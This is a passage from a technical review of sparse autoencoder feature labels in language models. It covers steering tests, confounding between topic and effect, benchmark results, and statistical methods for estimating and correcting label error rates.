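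Even the few features with two high scores could behave oddly. One was active on "contact" and had "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it made the model write "lenses" over and over. The name "contact" would fit this feature's input but not its effect.

### Steering features by their published names

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with features labeled on Neuronpedia and checked whether the effects matched the labels. Some matched very well. Steering with a feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" changed the model's favorite drink from a margarita to coffee.

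Another feature was labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on the word "exposure" in a passage about noise and new ideas and in a sentence about a photographer's camera settings. When Ronge and colleagues steered against the feature, the word disappeared from the model's text about photography too. Both tests suggest that the feature tracks the word itself, and that the label describes subjects in which the word is common.

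A feature labeled "references to coffee" turned out to respond to the letters "coff". Steering against it in text about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin", which changed the word but kept the meaning. Two features in other layers had the same label, but all three differed in what activated them and how they changed the output.

A result that is harder to interpret came from steering with a feature labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", which changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at all three strengths tested. The feature might cover more than pigeons, or the prompt may have favored common American birds. Ronge and colleagues looked for revealing cases rather than a representative sample, so their study doesn't show how common such mismatches are. It does show that steering can correct a topical name, especially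 when experimenters choose a subject the label leaves out.

### AxBench and the reply from topic labels

SAE features appeared to steer poorly on AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction, and including the concept the feature is named for. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. A feature with the wrong name therefore scores zero even if it strongly changes the output.

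Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE part of the benchmark on Gemma-2-9B, with and without a filter on the output score. The table compares their results with some of the original results. LoRA finetunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE steering (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
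| SAE steering, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it came before any filtering. In layer 31, repeating the experiment raised the rating from 0.140 to 0.387, and the filter added only 0.083. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the first increase. In layer 20, the filter accounted for most of the improvement. Some of AxBench's poor result therefore came from including features that hardly affect the output, and renaming those features would not have fixed it.

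In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen changed the names as well. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, where users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". A feature predicts a tag for a post if it is active on more than a share $\tau$ of the post's tokens. The match between a feature and a tag is a calibrated F1 score:

$$F_1^c=\max_\tau\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+\dfrac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi_\ell}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi_\ell)}\,FP+FN}$$

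$TP$ counts posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ those where it predicts a tag the post doesn't have, and $FN$ those where it misses the tag. $\pi_\ell$ is the share of posts with the tag. The constant $\pi_0$ makes scores for rare and common tags comparable, and Jørgensen and Hansen set it to 0.001. With this value, for a tag on 1% of posts, one false prediction lowers the score about as much as ten misses.

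They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered the model with each feature on 20 instructions. On several forums, the ratings were about equal to AxBench's figure for LoRA but below prompting. SAE steering also came close to prompting at including the named concept in the text. These results, obtained using only topic labels, are a large improvement on AxBench's SAE results.

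A topical name can correctly describe a feature's effect. A model steered with a "dinosaur" feature generated "Dino Academy" and "Mesozoic Mayhem" when prompted to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school.

But the method was bound to find features with steerable topics. The lowest value of $\tau$ was 5%, so a feature had to be active on more than 5% of tokens to predict a tag. A feature for hedged claims that was active on 2% of tokens would never qualify. The output-score filter then removed features with little effect on the model's predictions. The result shows that many SAE features with steerable topics exist, not that a topical label on a randomly chosen feature is likely to be right.

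The filter mattered less than the matching, and removing the filter lowered performance only modestly. Even without it, the selected features steered better than random ones under their old Neuronpedia labels. So the method improved the choice of features as well as their names, and the published averages don't fully separate the two effects.

Other differences from AxBench also helped or may have helped. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each feature, while AxBench used one value for all. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to follow than a long automated description. Their method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well.

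Tags can mislead in the same way as max-activating examples. Steering with the "equipment" feature made the model bring up shoes in its advice on eco-friendly holidays, and the judge rated the concept as absent. If posts tagged "equipment" often discuss shoes, a shoe feature would match the tag well. The judge makes mistakes too. It gave no credit to a "training" feature that filled the text with "hypertrophy", the technical term for muscle growth.

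Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering confirms the "ground truth" label because steering is a causal experiment, unlike reading examples from one dataset. Successful steering is good evidence for what the label claims about the feature's effect on output, at the strength tested, if it holds up against controls such as a comparison with random directions. It doesn't show that the feature is active whenever the subject comes up, or inactive otherwise.

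### Which label to report

An activation-based label is enough for someone who uses a feature only to search or sort text, as long as the label predicts the feature's activity on that kind of text. This use doesn't require the feature to make the model write about the subject, so a low output score is no reason to reject the label.

For steering, the output-based label should come first, with the layer and strength used to test it. A user who steers with the "contact" feature and gets "lenses" would find little help in its activation-based label. If steering and ablation show no clear effect on tokens, the entry should include that result instead of a name taken from the examples. Such results will be common in early layers and for features that mainly direct attention.

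A public directory or a safety audit needs both labels, because its users may want to find text, explain a prediction or change the model's behavior. The labels should stay in separate fields. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got their best results on the output test by placing them side by side, and merging them can add a claim that neither label established. For example, merging "political events" and "days, weeks and months" into "dates in political news" would add the claim that the feature is limited to politics.

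For the hedging feature, the entry might give "hedged claims, most strongly in medical text" as the input and, if steering confirmed it, "makes 'may' and 'appears' more likely" as the output. Compute is hardly a reason to leave out the output field, since vocabulary projection takes one matrix multiplication and an output score takes a single pass through the model.

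## When does a steering test support the wrong name?

A steering test can support a topical name if the feature's direction contains some of the topic, because raising the feature then adds that topic to the text, whatever else it does. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the usual check. To verify their names for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the researchers turned features up and down and looked for intuitive changes in the output. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model talk about the bridge. That output fits the name, but a single run like this can also fit other names that nobody tested.

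### Topic words from a mixed direction

Suppose that SAE training has mixed about two-thirds of the medical direction into the hedging feature, as in the earlier example of a dictionary with too few features. If $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{m}$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 for hedging and medicine, the feature's direction is

$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{\mathbf{h}+0.68\,\mathbf{m}}{\sqrt{1+0.68^2}}\approx 0.83\,\mathbf{h}+0.56\,\mathbf{m}.$$

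Steering at a strength of 1.8 adds 1.5 units of hedging and 1.0 of medicine, which is as much medicine as a medical passage contains. A model writing about a bridge might then produce "patients" and "dose" as well as "may" and "appears". A judge asked only whether the text is medical will say yes, and the label "medical text" passes the test.

To test which name fits, a researcher can subtract the medical part, $0.56\,\mathbf{m}$, and steer with the rest. If the hedges remain and the medical words disappear, the medical words came from the part that was subtracted. The researcher can also steer with $\mathbf{m}$ alone to see whether medical words appear without hedges. The judge should score every output for both hedging and medicine, on prompts about nonmedical subjects. The researcher can estimate $\mathbf{m}$ by comparing average activations on medical and other passages, but both groups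 should be free of hedges. Otherwise the estimate will contain some hedging, and subtracting it will weaken the hedging effect being tested.

A name can also misdescribe a feature's effect even when it identifies the right topic. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for a feature labeled "gender bias awareness". Asked to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and", the model without steering offered completions with both "he" and "she". At a steering factor of 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it ignored the sentence and discussed men in elementary teaching.

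When Anthropic raised the factor from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score on a standard set of questions rose by 10%, even though the output at 5 seems to confirm the label. One possible reason is that the model overemphasized gender. Anthropic also warns that its automated labels describe the topics of the text that activates a feature, and don't necessarily indicate which way the feature pushes the answers.

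### One feature at several strengths

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, treats a steering test as one cell in a grid. Each row is something the researcher can add to the activations: one feature's direction, the sum of several, or a random direction of similar size. The columns are strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The usual test adds only the labeled feature's direction, at one strength.

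Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model whose activation vectors have an average length of about 1,577 at the steered layer. One feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most often began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". As described earlier, this feature got labels about a contemplative framing when the labeler was given steered text. At each steering strength, the model answered eight questions such as "Are you sentient?" twelve times each.

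| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged as broken | Word diversity | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 93% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

The third column comes from a simple detector that flags answers with fewer than 20 characters, the same word six times in a row, or 21 identical characters in a row. Word diversity is the share of distinct words in an answer, relative to the unsteered answers. An intact answer repeats no five-word sequence and has more than 60% distinct words.

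Raising the feature makes disclaimers rarer, which a feature for disclaimers shouldn't do. At +500, the model often wrote about contemplation and the nature of thought instead, and words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. Disclaimers also almost vanish at −1000, so a researcher who tested only that setting might take the result as proof of the label.

Most of this contemplative text was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, compared with 89 without steering. The experiment is good evidence that the direction adds introspective vocabulary, but the evidence for a second coherent style comes from a small minority of answers.

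A feature in Gemma-2-2B-it with a similar label produced a cleaner result. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen lowered it to −200 while the model gave 36 answers to three introspective prompts. The share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Word diversity was 98% of normal, and 89% of the answers were intact.

They describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but 61% of these answers still contained a disclaimer, down from 97%, so most had both. Raising the feature to +200 left disclaimers at 97%, as expected from the label. So the Gemma label is incomplete rather than refuted, because it omits the feature's effect on whether the model writes "I" or "we".

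Strong steering can make a feature seem to change meaning when the model's output has only broken down. For a Qwen feature labeled "metaphysical questions", philosophical words appeared in 49% of answers without steering, 51% at +500 and 1.4% at +1000. At +1000, 89% of the answers were loops or nonsense, so the drop reflects a breakdown rather than a second meaning. For another feature, labeled "humans creating art", such words became steadily more common up to +500, where they appeared in 99% of mostly coherent answers.

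### Telling a new style from broken text

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next searched for similar switches among the 50 Qwen features most closely associated with introspective answers. They generated 12,000 answers at five strengths. To qualify, a feature's characteristic words had to become much rarer than at their peak, while the detector flagged fewer than 10% of answers. The text also had to remain reasonably predictable to the unsteered model, as measured by the average negative log-likelihood of its $T$ tokens:

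$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})$$

The limit was twice the normal value. Only one feature qualified, and steering with it produced strings such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". These passed the detector because no word occurred twice in a row.

The likelihood test favored the wrong answers because repetition is easier to predict than an unexpected style. The junk text scored 1.3 times the normal value, while the self-disclaimer feature scored 6.8 times the normal value at +500. That feature, the main Qwen example of a switch, failed the search both because of this score and because its characteristic words became more common instead of rarer.

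A second search looked for large changes in vocabulary. The ten most changed cases that passed an improved detector each got two reviews, and all twenty reviews found that the text had broken down, so the search found no further coherent case in Qwen. The strengths that change Qwen's style also make its text repetitive, so this result doesn't show that such cases are rare. Gemma and Llama stay coherent at some strengths where their style changes, but nobody ran the 50-feature search on them.

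Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the thresholds for the measure of intact answers by inspection and didn't check them against human ratings. Even so, word diversity is easy to calculate, and it revealed damage that the detector missed. In one test, diversity fell to 0.35 of normal, but the detector flagged no answers.

### Lowering three features at once

Tests of single features can also miss effects that features have together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen lowered three Qwen features labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Lowering any one by 500 left recipes and tire-changing instructions intact. Lowering all three by 500 sometimes produced text formatted like a recipe but with invented codes in place of content, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

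A larger push could explain this. The three directions have pairwise cosines of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{3+2(-0.018+0.236+0.110)}\approx 1.91.$$

Lowering all three by 500 therefore moves the activations about as far as lowering one by 956. The controls moved them a similar distance:

| What the experimenters subtracted | Strength | Answers with placeholder text |
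|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| One of 50 random directions | 1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| One of five other sets of three features | 500 | 0 of 360 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |

The random directions show that the size of the push can't explain the placeholders. They produced only six cases, and three of those were ordinary English such as "fiscal year (FY)". The other sets of three were active on everyday prompts and had no special connection to introspection. The detector flagged 8% to 54% of their answers as damaged, compared with 4% for the original set, but the placeholder text was specific to the original three.

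This is a problem for single-feature labels because all three names suggest features unrelated to recipes. Testing each feature alone would support that impression. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model needs at least some of these features to fill any text with meaningful content.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers had selected these features for being more active on introspective answers than on recipes, and they subtracted the directions whether or not the features were active, so the subtraction may have put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Setting the three activations to zero while the model writes a recipe would better test whether it needs them. The comparison with one feature at similar size is also uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (4.8% to 18.7% for three features, 0.2% to 6.0% for one).

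Part of the result also held in the other two models. In Gemma, raising three features together made 58% of answers to everyday prompts break down, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lowering three features broke 21% of such answers, compared with 12.5% for lowering one feature by the same distance and none for random directions. Feature directions did more damage than random ones in all three models, but it is less certain that combining features has a special effect.

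The study used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and took every feature from the same contrast between introspective and everyday prompts. It found one clean and one partial case of a changed style. These cases show that a label can describe only part of a feature's range, but not how often this happens or whether it happens to features for skills such as arithmetic.

### The usable range and effects on other subjects

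Anthropic steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For all 29, steering factors between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy, but stronger steering reduced it sharply. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Performance Gap* that feature steering can substantially degrade performance even when it controls the target behavior. A test that counts only words on the expected topic would miss this loss of performance.

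Even within the usable range, features affected the model's answers on subjects their labels don't mention. The "gender bias awareness" feature raised the model's age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50 percentage points more often and anti-immigration answers 21.6 points more often. A feature labeled for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers changed the anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points.

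The anti-abortion feature may encode conservative opinions more generally, with abortion as the subject of its strongest examples. That would be topical confounding, but Anthropic notes that the feature doesn't appear to be active on text about immigration. Another explanation is that the model associates the two opinions. When the instructions changed from generally supporting abortion rights to generally opposing abortion, anti-abortion answers rose by 70 points and anti-immigration answers by 35. The side effect was about half the main effect, much as with steering. However, strong support for abortion rights also produced more anti-immigration answers than general support did.

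Steering with a direction that overlaps with many others can also cause side effects by changing many later features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested 300 features in each of four models. In GPT-2 small, steering with features whose directions had closer neighbors tended to change more of the later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The best predictor was different in the other models, so close neighbors aren't a general warning sign.

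Side effects may also appear only on unfamiliar inputs. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* tested steering methods for making models refuse fewer harmless requests and invent fewer facts. These methods largely preserved fluency and related behavior under normal conditions, but consistently failed to preserve the related behavior when the inputs changed.

### Averages and reversed prompts

A positive average effect can hide prompts on which steering does the opposite. Suppose that raising the hedging feature increases a hedging score by 1.0 on medical prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on others. If 70% of the test prompts are medical, the average change is

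$$0.7\times 1.0+0.3\times(-0.5)=0.55.$$

The average supports the label "hedged claims", although the effect is reversed on every prompt outside medicine.

Reversals like this are common with steering vectors, which researchers make by averaging the difference between activations with and without a behavior. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested such vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of making the vectors on 36 such sets. All seven had a positive average effect, but steering had the opposite effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the set.

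Tan and colleagues found that question format explained some of the variation. Steering often worked better when the desired answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or option A rather than B, depending on the set. This happened even though they had balanced these formats when making the vectors. A test in which the desired answer was always "Yes" could make a vector look much more reliable than it is.

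These vectors are not SAE features, so the percentages may not carry over. But *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a similar case for an SAE feature. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". On average, the feature seemed important for the whole task, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in this example, and not when the sentence began "When Mary and John". The post recommends reporting the variance along with the average. For a topical label, results for each subject would be even more useful, because a high variance doesn't reveal which prompts are responsible.

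Duan measured how consistently SAE features change token scores across contexts by comparing the change in each context with the feature's average change. On a scale where 1 means all changes lie along one line, typical values were 0.5 to 0.9 in two small models and about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. This measure counts an exactly reversed effect as consistent, so simple reversals can't explain the low values.

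### Effects that depend on the context

An effect may vary because a feature works on whatever the prompt contains. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compare features tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, with features that support an operation, such as copying an earlier word. They ablated the same feature in $n$ contexts and measured the average similarity of the resulting changes in token scores, $\Delta_1,\ldots,\Delta_n$:

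$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_k)$$

A value near 1 means the feature changes the same tokens everywhere. Few features in Gemma-2-2B behaved this way. Features for facts more often had effects limited to a few directions, while features for operations mostly had scattered effects.

Features with scattered effects still contributed to the model's performance, although no fixed list of promoted words would describe them. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary answers to pairs of words, so the answer for "produce" and "smell" might be "find". Ablating nine of these features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

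A steering test can also support a topical name by mistake when all its prompts share that topic. A feature that helps the model copy an earlier word would promote "placebo" in a medical report and "girder" in an engineering one. If all the test prompts were medical, ablating the feature would make medical words less likely and seem to confirm the name "medical text". This could happen even if the feature's direction had no medical component, so subtracting the medical direction wouldn't help. The test would need prompts on other subjects.

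Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue more broadly that interpretations may fail when familiar associations no longer hold. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article "el". The neuron could respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or to men, which would not. Changing the neuron produces "el" under both interpretations, but a sentence about a female doctor could show which is correct.

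Lee and colleagues also suggest that a feature may have a different function where the usual association no longer holds. The translation example doesn't establish this, because the neuron could respond to men in every context, with the ambiguity only in the evidence. The features Hoang and colleagues studied are better evidence that effects depend on context, but different output words don't prove different functions. A copying feature does the same thing whether it promotes "placebo" or "girder". The label "repeats the word that followed this phrase earlier" would predict both, and a researcher could test it by checking whether the feature promotes the right word in text on a new subject.

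## How often are feature labels wrong, and how can the rate be measured?

Two recent checks of feature labels gave very different results. In August 2026, Meng and colleagues found that only 23 of 200 randomly chosen features, or 11.5%, had both a coherent pattern in their strongest examples and an accurate label. In November, three experts working with Kim and colleagues judged 45% to 51% of the features in another dictionary to be well explained.

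These results can both be right, because the two teams examined different features in different ways. A validation failure rate is the share of labels in a defined sample that fail a stated test. If label $i$ gets the score $s_i$ and needs at least $t$ to pass, the rate for $n$ labels is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i<t],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[s_i<t]$ is 1 for a label that fails and 0 for one that passes. The rate depends on the population of features, the test, the threshold $t$, and the judge, which is the person or model that applies the test. Changing any of these can change the rate without changing a single label.

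### Four choices that change the number

Meng and colleagues checked 200 features, and their results support at least three failure rates. The first is 88.5%, because 177 of the features lacked an accurate label. But for 155 of those 177, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern for a label to describe. Excluding those 155 features leaves 45, of which 22 had inaccurate labels, a rate of 49%. The third rate is 11%, which is those 22 as a share of all 200 features.

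The measured error rate also depends on the dictionary and on which of its features are sampled. This dictionary had about 262,000 features for layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, and its training method prioritized features with low index numbers. Meng and colleagues noticed that good labels were more common among those features, so a sample of only the first few hundred would have made the labels look better.

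A random sample gives every feature the same weight, although some contribute far more to the activations than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a feature's share of the total activation on an input its dominance:

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

An evaluation of more than 600 SAEs found that, in the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, out of thousands of features. To test the labels, a language model read each one and ranked three passages by how strongly the feature should activate on them. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. In BatchTopK, a common type of SAE, accuracy was 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. These average scores don't show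 how many labels are wrong, because the test doesn't pass or fail individual labels. But they suggest that a random sample of features slightly overstates the accuracy of the labels that users see most often.

The choice of test can make an even bigger difference, and can reverse the ranking of two labels. Suppose Zhang and Wang's three passages come from the strongest, middle and weakest thirds of the activating passages for the hedging feature in the earlier example. About 98%, 82% and 24% of these are medical. With the label "medical text", a scorer that ranks medical passages above others and breaks ties at random would get the order right 41% of the time. With "hedged claims", all three passages fit equally well, so the scorer would be right only 17% of the time unless it could judge how heavily each passage is hedged. In the detection test with random negatives, "medical text" scored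 0.82 and "hedged claims" scored 1.00.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, asks instead whether a label singles out its feature. Of 722 features that experts had labeled by hand, 593 (82.1%) shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns". Those labels may still be accurate, because the 101 features come from two models and 18 layers, and several could respond to plural nouns. The experts' notes on some of them mention "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", which the short label leaves out.

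The choice of threshold changes the result in the word-insertion tests of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. In layer 17 of Gemma-3-12B, with features chosen using mathematics problems, 54 of 100 supposed reasoning features showed a large effect. The number rises to 64 if medium effects are included, and to 79 if small ones are too.

Judges also disagree with each other. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to label features and had GPT-4.1-mini rate how well the new labels matched the ones on Neuronpedia. To check these ratings, a person compared 100 pairs of new labels, choosing the better match in each or calling it a tie. The person and GPT-4.1-mini agreed exactly in 64 cases and had opposite preferences in 3. With partial credit for near-agreement, the team reports 81.25%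 agreement. Both figures are fair descriptions of this judge, but they would lead to different corrections to a measured error rate.

### Different kinds of failure

One rate can combine failures with different causes. The hedging feature shows how they differ:

| Failure | Example of a label | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong topic | "medical text" | The feature is inactive on plain medical statements and active on hedges about bridges |
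| Too broad | "hedged or negated claims" | The feature is inactive on "The drug does not reduce pain" |
| Too narrow | "hedged medical claims" | The feature is active on hedges outside medicine |
| No coherent pattern | any label | Passages from the whole activation range have nothing in common |
| No causal effect | "makes the text more cautious" | Steering and ablation leave the hedges unchanged |

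Topical confounding can make a label too narrow or make it name the wrong topic. A better labeler could fix either error, but it couldn't find a pattern in a feature that has none. If a feature has no causal effect, that counts against its label only if the label claims one.

Whether a label is too narrow can also depend on whether it describes when the feature is active or how the feature affects the output. Zhang and Wang describe "feature sharding", in which several features are active in different contexts but add nearly the same direction to the activations. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens in the sample and the second on 57, but both were active on only 7. Adding each feature's direction on the same prompts changed the output in nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.94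 between the changes.

If an SAE had one feature for medical hedges and another for all other hedges, the label "hedged medical claims" would correctly describe what activates the first feature. But steering with that feature could add hedges to text on any subject, in which case the label would be too narrow to describe the feature's effect on the model's output.

### Estimating a rate from a sample

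Suppose a judge reads 200 randomly chosen labels and rejects 60 of them, or 30%. Another random sample would give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.30$, $n=200$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 37%. For the 45 coherent features, 22 of which had inaccurate labels, it is 35% to 63%.

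The interval accounts only for sampling error. For the 0 genuine reasoning features among 248, this formula would give an upper limit of 1.5%, but that limit doesn't account for doubts about the test itself, and the features weren't a random sample of the dictionary.

The judge's own mistakes need a separate correction. Let $\theta$ be the true share of bad labels, $q_1$ the share of bad labels that the judge rejects (its sensitivity), and $q_0$ the share of good labels that it passes (its specificity). The judge then rejects labels at the rate

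$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If the judge rejects 85% of bad labels and passes 90% of good ones, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{0.30+0.90-1}{0.90+0.85-1}=\frac{0.20}{0.75}\approx 27\%.$$

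Applying the same formula to both ends of the Wilson interval gives about 19% to 36%. The correction is small here because the judge rejects about 15 good labels and passes about 8 bad ones, and these mistakes partly cancel.

This interval treats the judge's accuracies as known. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of labels whose quality they have established more carefully. With $m_1$ bad and $m_0$ good labels in that set, the standard error is approximately

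$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\hat\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\hat\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}.$$

With 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval widens to about 16% to 37%. With 25 of each, it is 12% to 42%, so a researcher with only a small calibration set learns little from a large main sample.

The denominator $q_0+q_1-1$ measures how much better the judge is than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting it along with both accuracies, because corrected estimates become unstable when it is small. For a judge that rejects 60% of bad labels and passes 60% of good ones, the denominator is only 0.2. If that judge rejected 30% of a sample, the corrected rate of bad labels would be −50%, which is impossible.

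The paper also warns against using one calibration set for several models without justification. The same problem arises if the mix of errors differs between the calibration set and the main sample. Suppose the judge catches 95% of labels that are plainly wrong but only 45% of those with an unnecessary topic. If 20% of the bad labels in the calibration set are topical, the judge's overall sensitivity is 85%, as in the example. If half of the bad labels in the main sample are topical, its sensitivity there is 70%, and the corrected rate should be 33% instead of 27%. Researchers who care about topical confounding therefore need to measure the judge's sensitivity to that error separately, since it may be close to zero if the judge is shown only activating passages.

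### Sorting a whole dictionary

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help people find out why labels fail. They tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with 20 activating passages, five from each quarter of its activations. Each feature also had three labels, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label had fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

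Three researchers with interpretability experience each spent about two hours on the task. They first looked for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily. For instance, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The researchers then judged whether the labels fit the passages and looked for the cause when a label didn't fit. A classifier trained on each researcher's judgments sorted most of the features that the researcher hadn't read.

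In the results below, the number in brackets is how many features the expert put in the category personally:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Labels miss a surface pattern | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Labels miss a topic, domain or tone | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
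| Arbitrary split | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

By these counts, 84% to 90% of the failures come from the feature and the rest from the labelers. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE would help more than improving the labelers' instructions. All three experts agreed on the main cause, which supports this conclusion, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

The main reason is that the experts categorized only 88, 85 and 106 features themselves. The first expert's count of 731 features with a missed topic is based on two direct judgments. The experts also didn't read a random sample, because the system chose typical cases first and then ones that were difficult for the classifier.

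To check the results, one author used Claude Opus 4.8 to help categorize the 233 features that at least one expert had categorized personally. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with this reference set by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Unlike the F1 score that Jørgensen and Hansen used, it puts no extra weight on false predictions.

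| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert with the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert's own judgments | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The classifier's judgments | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The combined result of 0.62 is mediocre, though not as bad as it looks. Only 11 reference features had a missed topic and 16 had a missed surface pattern, so a few mistakes on these lower the average considerably. But the score covers only the features that the experts had read. The other 16,151 features depend on the classifier, which did much worse. Kim and colleagues point out that the reference set contains unusually difficult cases, so the classifier may do better on the rest of the dictionary, but nobody has checked.

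The near-even split between good and bad labels may partly reflect the system's default threshold. The system marks every feature with an average score below 0.35 as needing revision, and Kim and colleagues chose this value partly because it makes the two groups roughly equal in size. The experts could change the threshold or overrule the decision later, but a different default might have shifted the 45% to 51% range.

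Even so, the experts noticed failures that the scores missed. When score thresholds replaced human judgment, they passed 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set as well explained and put only 10% in the right category. They also passed 84% of the features that really were well explained. For detecting incoherent features, the thresholds therefore have $q_1=0.42$ and $q_0=0.84$, so the denominator in the correction is only 0.26. Dividing by it would make any sampling error in the observed rate almost four times as large.

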